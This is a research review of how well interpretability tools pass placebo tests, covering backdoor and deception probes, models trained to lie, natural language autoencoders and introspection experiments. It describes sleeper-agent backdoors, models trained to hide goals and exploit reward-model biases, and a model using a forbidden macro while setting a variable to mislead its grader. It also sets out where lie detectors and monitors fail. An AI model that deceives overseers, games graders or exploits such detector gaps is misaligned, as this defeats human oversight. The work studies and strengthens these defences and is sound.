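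The way researchers plant a backdoor probably explains this. They train the model on many similar prompts where a single cue determines whether it should give a safe or harmful answer, which rewards a large internal difference between the two cases. A model that unintentionally learned to deceive its developers during training might have no such cue. Anthropic warns that the signal may be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoors, and leaves open whether the method would work on natural deception.

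Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) also found that planted backdoors leave clear traces. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, they report that poisoned models tend to memorise the data used to poison them, and that the models' attention heads and output probabilities show distinctive patterns when the trigger is present.

These results concern prompts that already contain the trigger. That is enough for monitoring a deployed model, because the backdoor works only when the trigger is in the prompt. But an auditor examining a model before release has to find the trigger first. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection, found that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

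A probe of this kind may also depend on the model treating its behaviour as wrong. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) built one probe from two of Anthropic's yes-or-no questions and two others from more varied material. All three caught a "liar" model 96% to 100% of the time but missed a "fanatic", a model that pursues harmful behaviour without seeing it as a deception.

A harmless backdoor would be a useful placebo. Researchers could train a model to write its code comments in French when the year is 2024, with as many examples as Anthropic used for the security flaws. If the "helpful AI" direction also separated 2023 from 2024 in that model, it would be detecting any backdoor, harmful or not. Researchers cannot use the untrained Claude 2 for this test because it has no backdoor.

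### Steering with the same direction

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They were worried about "abliterated" models, which are open models altered to stop refusing requests. Whoever altered such a model could also have added a backdoor, and more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their name.

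They built a direction from six of Anthropic's questions, but steering the models along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

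The trigger direction is a positive control, since it shows that steering can affect these backdoors. The failure of the six-question direction is therefore evidence against the claim that the models use that direction to decide whether to misbehave. The direction could still detect backdoors, because a direction can be useful for detection even if steering with it doesn't work.

A little geometry shows how. Let Δ be the difference between the average activations with and without the trigger, and let *v* be a probe direction of length 1 at an angle *θ* to Δ. The separation that the probe sees, in standard deviations, is

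|Δ| cos *θ* / *σ*,

where *σ* is how much ordinary prompts vary along *v*. This can be large even if cos *θ* is only 0.1, as long as *σ* is small. But to undo the whole of Δ by steering along *v*, a researcher would have to push by |Δ|/cos *θ*, or ten times the length of Δ. Nearly all of that push would go in directions unrelated to the trigger, and could easily break the model. A direction built from the trigger is close to Δ, so it needs a much smaller push.

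Another possible explanation is that the six-question direction is a poor detector in these smaller models, in which case we would not expect it to steer them. Measuring its AUROC on the same 16 models would test this.

Work on truth and deception shows similar gaps between what probes detect and what controls a model's answers. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, the models called 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% normally, and the truth probes' readings shifted in the same direction. But removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that the representations useful for detecting deception can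 differ from those useful for controlling it.

### Apollo Research's deception probes

Backdoor probes predict a planted behaviour, but most deception probes are meant to detect lies in general. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the best-known ones in 2025. They trained one probe on true facts that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and another on short role-plays in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone. They tested the probes on situations in which the model deceived without being told to, such as one involving insider trading.

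Researchers usually report a deception probe's performance as the share of deceptive responses it catches at a fixed false alarm rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose a threshold that should flag 1% of responses from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and responses. They reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at that threshold.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores every token and averages the scores over a response, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of those averages. The code instead used the 99th percentile of the individual token scores, pooled across all responses. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive responses in the role-play test, down from 96%.

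The correction lowered the number of catches, so the original threshold must have been too low, with more than 1% of the ordinary answers exceeding it. Pooling may have caused this by giving long answers more weight. A one-line answer with a high score counts as a full false alarm but adds only a few tokens to the pool. The correction didn't change how well the probe ranked responses, so its AUROC would not have revealed the problem.

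Ordinary answers are also an easy placebo population for a deception probe, because they differ from deceptive responses in topic, tone and setting as well as in honesty. Gupta and colleagues tried sarcasm and rehearsed lines, which are closer to deceptive responses, and the probes often flagged them. They also tested a translator who passes on somebody else's deceptive line. They note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their own probes can react to the topic of deception.

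### Truth, obedience and role-play

The first Apollo probe may detect the instruction to be honest or deceptive rather than deception itself, because its training facts are the same in both conditions and only the instruction differs. Jayabahu found that probes trained on this kind of contrast do not consistently rank a model's actual lies above its honest answers in a game.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested both Apollo probes on Llama 3.3 70B, along with Anthropic's "helpful AI" pair. Besides the tests with personas and with square brackets, they used two others. In one, examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model becomes more likely to give a false answer than a true one. In the other, the model plays a character who privately believes something false but might not say it. These are the AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones:

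| Probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | False answer more likely | Character believes falsehood | False answer obeys instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "helpful AI" pair | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Apollo, honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-plays | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

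Anthropic designed its pair to detect defection rather than false statements, so the pair's low scores do not contradict the sleeper agent result. But they show that a probe with an AUROC of 0.993 on one kind of misbehaviour can be useless for another.

The Apollo probe trained on instructions scores below chance when true and false answers share a prompt, which would be expected if it mostly detects the instruction. The role-play probe performs much better in this setting, except when the false answer is the one that follows the instruction.

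Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own simple linear probe, which can pass these tests. The training data consisted of true and false statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols, plus questions where the system prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer. They labelled both the right and wrong answers to these questions by whether they were correct. A probe that detected obedience would get these examples backwards, so the trained probe has to rely on something else. The perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because the training data broke the same correlations. The score of 0.976 is more impressive, because the training data contained none of the personas. On two Gemma models, the probe also scored at least 0.900 in both persona tests.

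It is unclear whether a deception detector should pass the persona tests. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther persona's false answer as a lie, because it contradicts what the model normally says and could mislead a user. Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant persona's false answer as honest, because the character doesn't know it is false. A probe that detects falsehood would do well by the first standard but raise false alarms by the second. Since a probe that passes one of these tests may well fail the other, the developer has to decide which standard the probe is meant to meet before choosing a placebo.

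There may also be no single pattern for deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares the scores of probes built from prompts for different types of deception and argues against relying on a single probe. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* cites earlier evidence that models can represent different types of deception differently, although some types overlap heavily. A probe's success on one type is therefore weak evidence that it will work on others.

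One response is to use more flexible probes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) introduces a probe that combines activations from every layer and token position, and reports that it detects sabotage and deception that the model does not put into words. This would be an important advance if the result holds after controlling for confounders such as obedience. A probe this flexible also needs stricter control tasks than a linear one.

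### Models trained to lie

Most of these tests use models instructed to lie. The more worrying case is a model that has learned to lie during training, and Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to create suitable positive controls for it. This is difficult because a model trained to claim that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may repeat the sentence without any belief at all. In either case the model isn't lying, so a lie detector is right not to flag the claim.

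Researchers surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They therefore trained 13 new models that reason openly about a secret and then deny it. One believes that its user is female. It uses the feminine form when asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, but claims not to know the user's gender when the user asks directly. The researchers kept only responses in which the written reasoning showed the belief. They also checked some of the models on new tasks where the belief mattered only indirectly.

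They compared an Apollo-style probe with three other detectors. For the first, they asked the model "did you lie?" and ran a probe on the activations at its answer. For the second, they asked it 50 unrelated questions and looked for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The third was another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the transcript and the written reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5.

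| Detector | Prompted lies | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Language model that reads the reasoning | – | 0.82 |

If the Apollo-style probe's false alarm rate were still 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught only 5% of the lies. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem is the threshold, which was set on ordinary answers and does not suit these conversations.

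To test the same behaviour without the training, Cooney and colleagues then gave the original models, which had not been trained to lie, a system prompt with the same secret about the user's gender. The Apollo-style probe did badly here too, so it cannot handle this kind of lie even without the training. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training the models to lie had weakened this probe.

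Lies told on request do not appear harder to detect in larger models. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on the more capable ones. The researchers conclude that probes may be useful as one auditing tool among several, but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. They did not train any model to evade the detectors, which would be a harder test.

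### What the text already reveals

The language model judge that read the transcripts did best on the models trained to lie, but the comparison favours it. The researchers had selected responses whose written reasoning revealed the secret, and the judge could read that reasoning. A fairer test would hide the reasoning from the judge and measure how much the probe adds to what anyone could infer from the answer alone.

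*AgentDecept* (October 2026) shows why this baseline matters. It looked for falsification by Gemini agents working under pressure. Outsiders cannot see Gemini's activations, so the researchers replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and ran a probe on that model's activations. The probe's AUROC was 0.979.

GLM did not falsify anything and had no access to what Gemini "knew", so the probe must have detected something in the text. This is fine for auditing agents, the use the paper proposes. But it means that a probe on a model's own activations could reach 0.979 without detecting anything about that model's beliefs. To claim that a probe detects more than what is in the text, researchers would have to show that it does better on the model that lied than on a second model reading the same transcript.

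Despite its high AUROC, the probe also missed many of the runs with falsification when the threshold kept false alarms rare. It caught 56.8% of them when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at 1%. Even at the 1% rate, an honest run of 50 turns would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if the turns were independent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

### Looking for truth without labels

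Many of these difficulties come from labels that coincide with something else, such as an instruction. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2023, avoids labels altogether. It turns each question into two texts, *x*⁺ with the answer "yes" and *x*⁻ with the answer "no", and fits a probe *p* that gives each text a number between 0 and 1. If *p* measures the probability that a text is true, the two numbers should add up to one, and one of them should be close to zero. The method therefore minimises

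[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²,

averaged over all the questions. The hope was that a model's knowledge would be the main thing in its activations to satisfy these conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features also satisfy these conditions. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning a city, let *g* be 1 if the question has it and 0 if it doesn't, and set *p*(*x*⁺) = *g* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *g*. The two numbers add up to one and one of them is always zero, so a probe for cities has zero loss, the same as a perfect probe for truth.

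This theorem, like the one about flexible alignment maps, assumes a probe with no limit on what it can compute. Contrast-consistent search normally uses a linear probe, which can find only features that the network already represents linearly. The experiments are therefore at least as important as the proof. Farquhar and colleagues created settings in which another feature was more prominent than knowledge, and the resulting classifiers predicted that feature. The researchers expect future methods to have the same problem, for instance in distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

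The claim that the method finds knowledge fails this placebo test. The method may still find truth when truth is the most prominent feature, but a researcher would need labels to know whether it had.

A newer method, from *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), does better on a narrower claim. It tries to identify which multiple-choice answer a model knows to be correct when the model conceals this. An ordinary probe scored 0.985, but it dropped to chance when the researchers trained it on honest answers and tested it on concealment. Their method subtracts the average activation over each question's options, then compares the options with each other. The subtraction removes anything the options share, including the topic and the instruction to conceal.

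This version still worked when the task changed from honest answers to concealment. On one model instructed to deceive, it picked the right option 42% of the time against a baseline of 20% (permutation test, p < 0.001). The positive control scored only 34%, which suggests that the low figure is due more to this model's unusual activations than to concealment. Standardising the activations raised the score to 73.5%. Finding the direction requires almost no labels, and the researchers use them only to choose among candidates and check the result.

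### Which placebos each claim has faced

| Claim | Passed | Failed or nearly failed | Test that would add most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probe detects a sleeper agent's defection | Model without a backdoor, trigger without defection, 1,000 random directions | Obvious true-or-false questions did almost as well | A harmless backdoor |
| Backdoored models use that direction | None | Random directions in 16 models | Detection scores on the same models |
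| Apollo's probes detect deception | Ordinary answers, with 73.2% of role-play lies caught | Sarcasm and rehearsed lines, obedient false answers, models trained to lie | A second model that reads the same text |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' probe detects falsehood | Shared persona prompts, three correlates of truth | None so far | Models trained to lie |
| Contrast-consistent search finds knowledge | None of those described here | Other prominent features | Questions on which knowledge and a character's beliefs differ |
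| Comparing options reveals concealed knowledge | Shuffled labels, change from honesty to concealment | None so far | Open-ended answers |

The harmless backdoor and the second reader would be easy to add. Researchers already know how to plant backdoors, and any team that has saved its transcripts can replay them through another model. If that second model detected lies as well as a probe on the lying model's own activations did, the developer could still use the probe as an alarm, but could not cite it in a safety case as evidence of what the lying model believed.

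## Judging tools that put a model's internal states into words

A probe can only detect a property that someone has chosen beforehand. Several newer tools instead write sentences about whatever a model's activations contain, and researchers have also asked models to describe their own activations. Both methods are meant to describe what is in the activations. But a language model writes the descriptions, and it can often give a plausible account of another model's behaviour from the conversation alone. The right placebo therefore gives the same describing model everything except the activations, including the transcript, any special training and the same number of attempts. If it does equally well without them, its success is not evidence that it can read activations.

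### From an activation to a paragraph and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in May 2026. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code, which in an NLA is a passage of English. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of that activation. The reconstructor predicts the activation from the description alone.

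Training works as follows:

1. Researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points and record the activation at the last token, at one middle or late layer.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each text and summarises what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
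3. The verbalizer writes new descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each one into an activation.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to reduce its own error. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the writing style it learned in step 2.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

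FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

The score is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. The summaries alone give 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models. The score does not reward true or even readable descriptions. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score kept rising.

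Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the team to training data with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already computed the answer itself, and a separate circuit analysis supported this.

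Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether the activations were needed to think of these causes. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper, without the causes, to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, whose training data predate that paper. Each model listed its five best guesses, ten times per behaviour. Both models included the published cause in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time for every behaviour. Whoever wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made them easier to guess. Even so, the four cases are only weak evidence that NLAs suggest causes that a model reading just a summary of the behaviour would miss.

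### What a good reconstruction shows

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's theme were true more often than specific details, as were statements that recurred at several tokens. Deleting a true statement also hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though only on average. The researchers therefore read descriptions for their themes and look for other evidence before relying on them.

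These checks cover only statements about the text, which anyone can compare with the text, but the statements that matter for safety are about the model. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead the grader, and there is no record to check that interpretation against.

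Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successfully reconstructing an activation from its description doesn't show that the description is correct. It shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, as a postal address identifies a house, but the description can still be wrong about what the activation does.

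*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports an experiment that supports the distinction. It used the reconstructor of a publicly released NLA to judge which of several descriptions gave the reconstruction closest to the real activation. The NLA's own description beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then rewrote descriptions to make one claim about the conversation false. The original beat the altered versions only 60.2% of the time (n = 35, standard error 6.7 points). The 95% interval is about 47% to 73%, so the judge may have been guessing. A human auditor has a harder task, because the judge could compare each reconstruction with the real activation.

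In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) reached a similar result by altering 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The 2% is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. The reconstructions stayed accurate when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions but became far less accurate when he masked the content words, so they seem to depend on the general subject.

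The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. Denamganaï also found no sign of a code. But when Dingeto trained small NLAs on invented stories with known contents, a code developed in all five standard runs. The codes were detected because a second reconstructor, trained separately, could not use them. The released NLAs have passed this test so far, but developers would need to repeat it for each new NLA.

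Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions reflect something that affects behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number after a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model gave odd numbers much more often than it had without steering, and more often than when steered with a random vector. An equally large edit to an unrelated part of the description would be a stricter placebo. Šekrst and Geld add that even a clear effect would not show that the model *believes* even numbers earn a reward, since steering a stored copy of the instruction would have the same effect.

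### What the text already contains

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran the text-only placebo on two older tools. Patchscopes inserts an activation from one run of a model into another run and lets the model continue writing. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations. Earlier researchers had tested both tools on facts such as a country's currency, using activations from a text that names the country. For the placebo, Li and colleagues gave the same model only the text and the question.

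On Llama 3.1 8B, LIT answered 64% of the questions correctly, Patchscopes 38% and the text-only placebo 64%. On Ministral 8B, they scored 61%, 27% and 68%. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the original text from the activations, and an ordinary Llama that read the recovered text did about as well as LIT. The tools might therefore do little more than recover the text and answer from general knowledge.

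Li and colleagues trained a target model on biographies of invented people to find out whose knowledge the tools report. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when each person's details fitted the stereotypes of their name, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the details among the people. With made-up countries, foods and games, neither tool got any answers right, even though the target model had learned the facts.

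They then trained the reporting model on made-up biographies too. These are the averages over six kinds of fact:

| Tool | Target model had learned the facts | Target model had not |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 35% | 37% |
| LIT | 24% | 27% |

The right-hand column is a placebo because the target model there has never seen the biographies, so its activations don't contain the facts in them. The tools did just as well there, so the answers came from the reporting model's own knowledge or from guessing. Guessing correctly is fairly easy when each question has at most ten possible answers.

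These experiments used small models and mostly factual questions, and they predate NLAs. But an NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, which makes it even harder to tell whether a description draws on the target's knowledge or the verbalizer's own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use their main tests of NLA descriptions to compare NLAs with one another, and they say that a model given the full text would probably score well on all of them.

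In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for facts that a model represents but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B for a blogger's age group, a book's period, or an essay writer's native language. Qwen answered either from the document or from natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of four to eight of its activations on that document. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question.

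This is some of the best evidence that an NLA can draw out information the model would not otherwise state. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen by reading the documents alone, so a more capable reader could find the information in the text. The comparison also favors the descriptions, because the verbalizer had special training and the Qwen that read the documents did not. A closer placebo would be to train a copy of Qwen for just as long to describe documents from their text, then give those descriptions to Qwen.

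Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make an NLA less useful. Its descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction improved, so a higher FVE does not reliably mean that an auditor will learn more. A short final phase of training that rewarded true statements made the descriptions more accurate, with little loss elsewhere.

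### Predicting what an edit will do

Karvonen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether tools that read a model's activations help auditors explain why it did something strange. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for strange behaviour in response to prompts taken mostly from real chatbot conversations.

The investigation of Google's open model Gemma-3-27B started with 4,714 prompts and 30 sampled responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out unexpected behaviours and investigated each with roughly 10 to 15 experiments. In each experiment, Opus edited the prompt, sampled 30 new responses and measured how much the rate of the behaviour changed. For example, one prompt contained a function called randomNum, with parameters "max" and "min". Gemma described the function's range wrongly in 26 of 30 responses. After Opus renamed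 the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30. Opus then wrote an explanation of the behaviour, and a separate judge scored how well the experiments supported it.

This produced 1,408 investigations. Karvonen and colleagues judged claims by the measured results rather than the written explanations, because some of the explanations are probably wrong or incomplete. They counted a claim that an edit matters as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. After removing vague, unrepeatable and confounded cases, they had 1,294 claims.

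An agent then read the transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would matter. In the placebo condition, it had only the transcript. In the others, it could also call one tool up to five times: an NLA, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. These are the AUROCs:

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
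|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with 1,497 claims. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of calls and tokens, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising each tool's prompts and settings, but found no improvement.

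The tools did affect the agents' answers. The NLA changed Opus's answer on 16% of the true claims, where the edit mattered, and 10% of the false ones, where it did not, usually towards "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones, which roughly cancelled out. In one case, Gemma had copied the name of a streamer, "xqc", from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that the default did not matter.

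The descriptions also rarely connected a cause with its effect. A judge checked the descriptions the agent had requested for a subset of 479 true claims, and for only three claims found a statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour. Vaguer clues were more common, but they added almost nothing to what the agent could predict from the transcript.

The transcript alone gives an AUROC of 0.81, and it is unclear how much a tool could improve on this. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, and Karvonen and colleagues say that the highest achievable score is unknown. They could not include steering or other interventions, because these come close to running the experiment. The study therefore has no positive control of its own, though the same kinds of tools have helped in audits of models with planted behaviours.

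The behaviours were also simpler than those in Anthropic's system cards, and each had a cause that someone could remove by editing the prompt. Samuel Marks, one of the study's authors, writes in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* that he expects interpretability to help most where such edits are hard to make, for instance when a model refrains from serious harm only because it has recognised a test. He still thought the tools could plausibly have helped here, and became less confident in them when they did not.

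System cards usually make claims about what a model believed, not about what an edit would do, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that these claims often imply a prediction. For example, the claim that a model thought bypassing a permission was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed it otherwise. They conclude that such causal claims are "suggestive evidence" at most, and note that most case studies in system cards do not report what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone. In the macro case, a reader without any tool could easily have suspected an attempt to mislead after seeing a false variable called "No_macro_used" in the code.

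### Finding a planted goal

The best-known audit of this kind uses a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and other researchers described in 2025. They trained it on invented documents about a research paper that lists 52 biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

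Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three with access to its weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. This does not show that looking at the activations helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained the invented documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the two kinds of access separately. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the planted model with different sets of tools. A run counted as a success if the agent's report established that the model knew its habits were documented biases of reward models. Agents with an NLA sometimes succeeded without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved. The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. When agents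 could search only the pretraining data, they often found the invented documents almost at once, and the NLA did not improve their results. It also did not help them find significantly more of the individual biases.

The NLA's success might instead come from its verbalizer's own knowledge, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the planted model and had already learned from the invented documents. Li and colleagues showed with their biographies that a reporting model can answer from its own knowledge regardless of what the activations contain. The verbalizer might therefore mention reward models whenever the activations represent a recipe. One result against this explanation is that NLAs for a later layer did not mention reward models, although they often mentioned particular biases. A direct test would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku writing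 the same recipes.

An auditor may not care which explanation is right, since the verbalizer's knowledge came from the model under investigation and the audit found the goal either way. But the stronger claim that the model was *thinking* about reward models when it added the chocolate depends on which explanation is right. The audit also covers only one planted goal, no matter how many times the agent ran.

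In AuditBench, the tool that most raised the investigator's success rate used other models to generate varied prompts and did not read activations. Some tools that did read activations also helped.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest why activation-reading tools do better on planted behaviours than on natural ones. The narrow training used to plant a behaviour often leaves a concept active even when nothing in the prompt concerns it. With a model trained to keep a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for concepts that are active at the start of its answer but absent from the conversation. In the CHIVE cases, the cause was in the prompt, and the difficulty was working out which part mattered. A tool that finds planted goals may therefore be good at detecting concepts unrelated to the conversation but much worse at explaining ordinary behaviour. A hidden goal that developed during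 normal training might stand out less than a planted one.

### Asking the model itself

A model can also describe its own internal states. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. By this definition, a model that infers its own state from the conversation is not introspecting, since another model could do the same.

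In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes a test he designed in late 2025 to remove such clues. The researcher computes a vector for a concept such as "bread", tells the model that someone may inject a thought into its activations, and adds the vector in only some trials. The researcher then asks whether the model notices an injected thought and what it is about. To succeed, the model has to report the injection before it writes anything that reveals the concept, and then name the concept correctly. The conversation is the same in every trial, so the text up to the model's report cannot reveal the answer.

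Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, which is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 3%. Lindsey also injected random vectors, which led the model to report a thought less often. He also asked unrelated questions whose answer was "no", to check that injections did not simply make the model say "yes". He describes the ability as highly unreliable.

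The controls do not rule out an explanation without introspection. An injection could disturb the model enough to make it answer "yes", and the "bread" vector would then make it more likely to write "bread", as steering vectors do. Together, these two effects would look like a success. Random vectors test the first effect, but only if they disturb the model as much as the concept vector does, and matching their length does not ensure this.

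*Introspection or entropy?* looks for a bias toward "yes" in open models by checking whether an injection also makes that answer more likely on unrelated factual questions. It concludes that current open models do not meet its conditions for introspection. Other researchers found that large open models could detect injections but often made up the concept, and their most common wrong guess was "apple". This suggests that the models detected a disturbance but could not identify it.

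Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably distinguish changes injected into their internal states from changes to the input. They suggest that models detect anything unusual rather than internal changes in particular. They also re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the test fails the text-only placebo.

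*Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* provides evidence on the other side. It reports that an open model almost always denies an injection, but that the injection slightly raises the probability of "yes". When the model was given helpful information about introspection, detection rose to 39.2% in the full experiments, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points and unrelated questions showed smaller shifts. A simple bias towards "yes" would have raised false alarms more. But vague, poetic and technically wrong explanations worked about as well as accurate ones, so the model was probably not using the explanation to find its own earlier activations.

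Training models to deny having mental states might also hide an ability to introspect. When researchers removed the directions associated with refusal from one model, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Detection rose much more than false alarms did, but a model that notices any disturbance could produce the same pattern.

A comment on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* proposes a stricter test, which injects a concept into one of five sentences and asks the model which one. A bias towards answering "yes" can't raise the score, and guessing is right only 20% of the time. The commenter reports that larger models do better. To answer Singh and colleagues' objection, the test would also need trials with an odd word in one sentence and an injection in another, to see whether models can tell the two apart.

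Another approach is to train models to predict themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 23,944 examples of how prompt edits changed its own behaviour, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples about Qwen. Llama is a close placebo because it had the same training data but no access to Qwen's internal states. It predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same held with the roles reversed. Other researchers had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models on narrower questions about hints, so the advantage may be real but fragile.

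In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviews a year of work on concept injection and repeats the experiments on a wide range of models. He also tests how much of the results rival explanations can account for, and examines how training models to deny mental states affects their answers. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection, which weakens the case for introspection without ruling it out.

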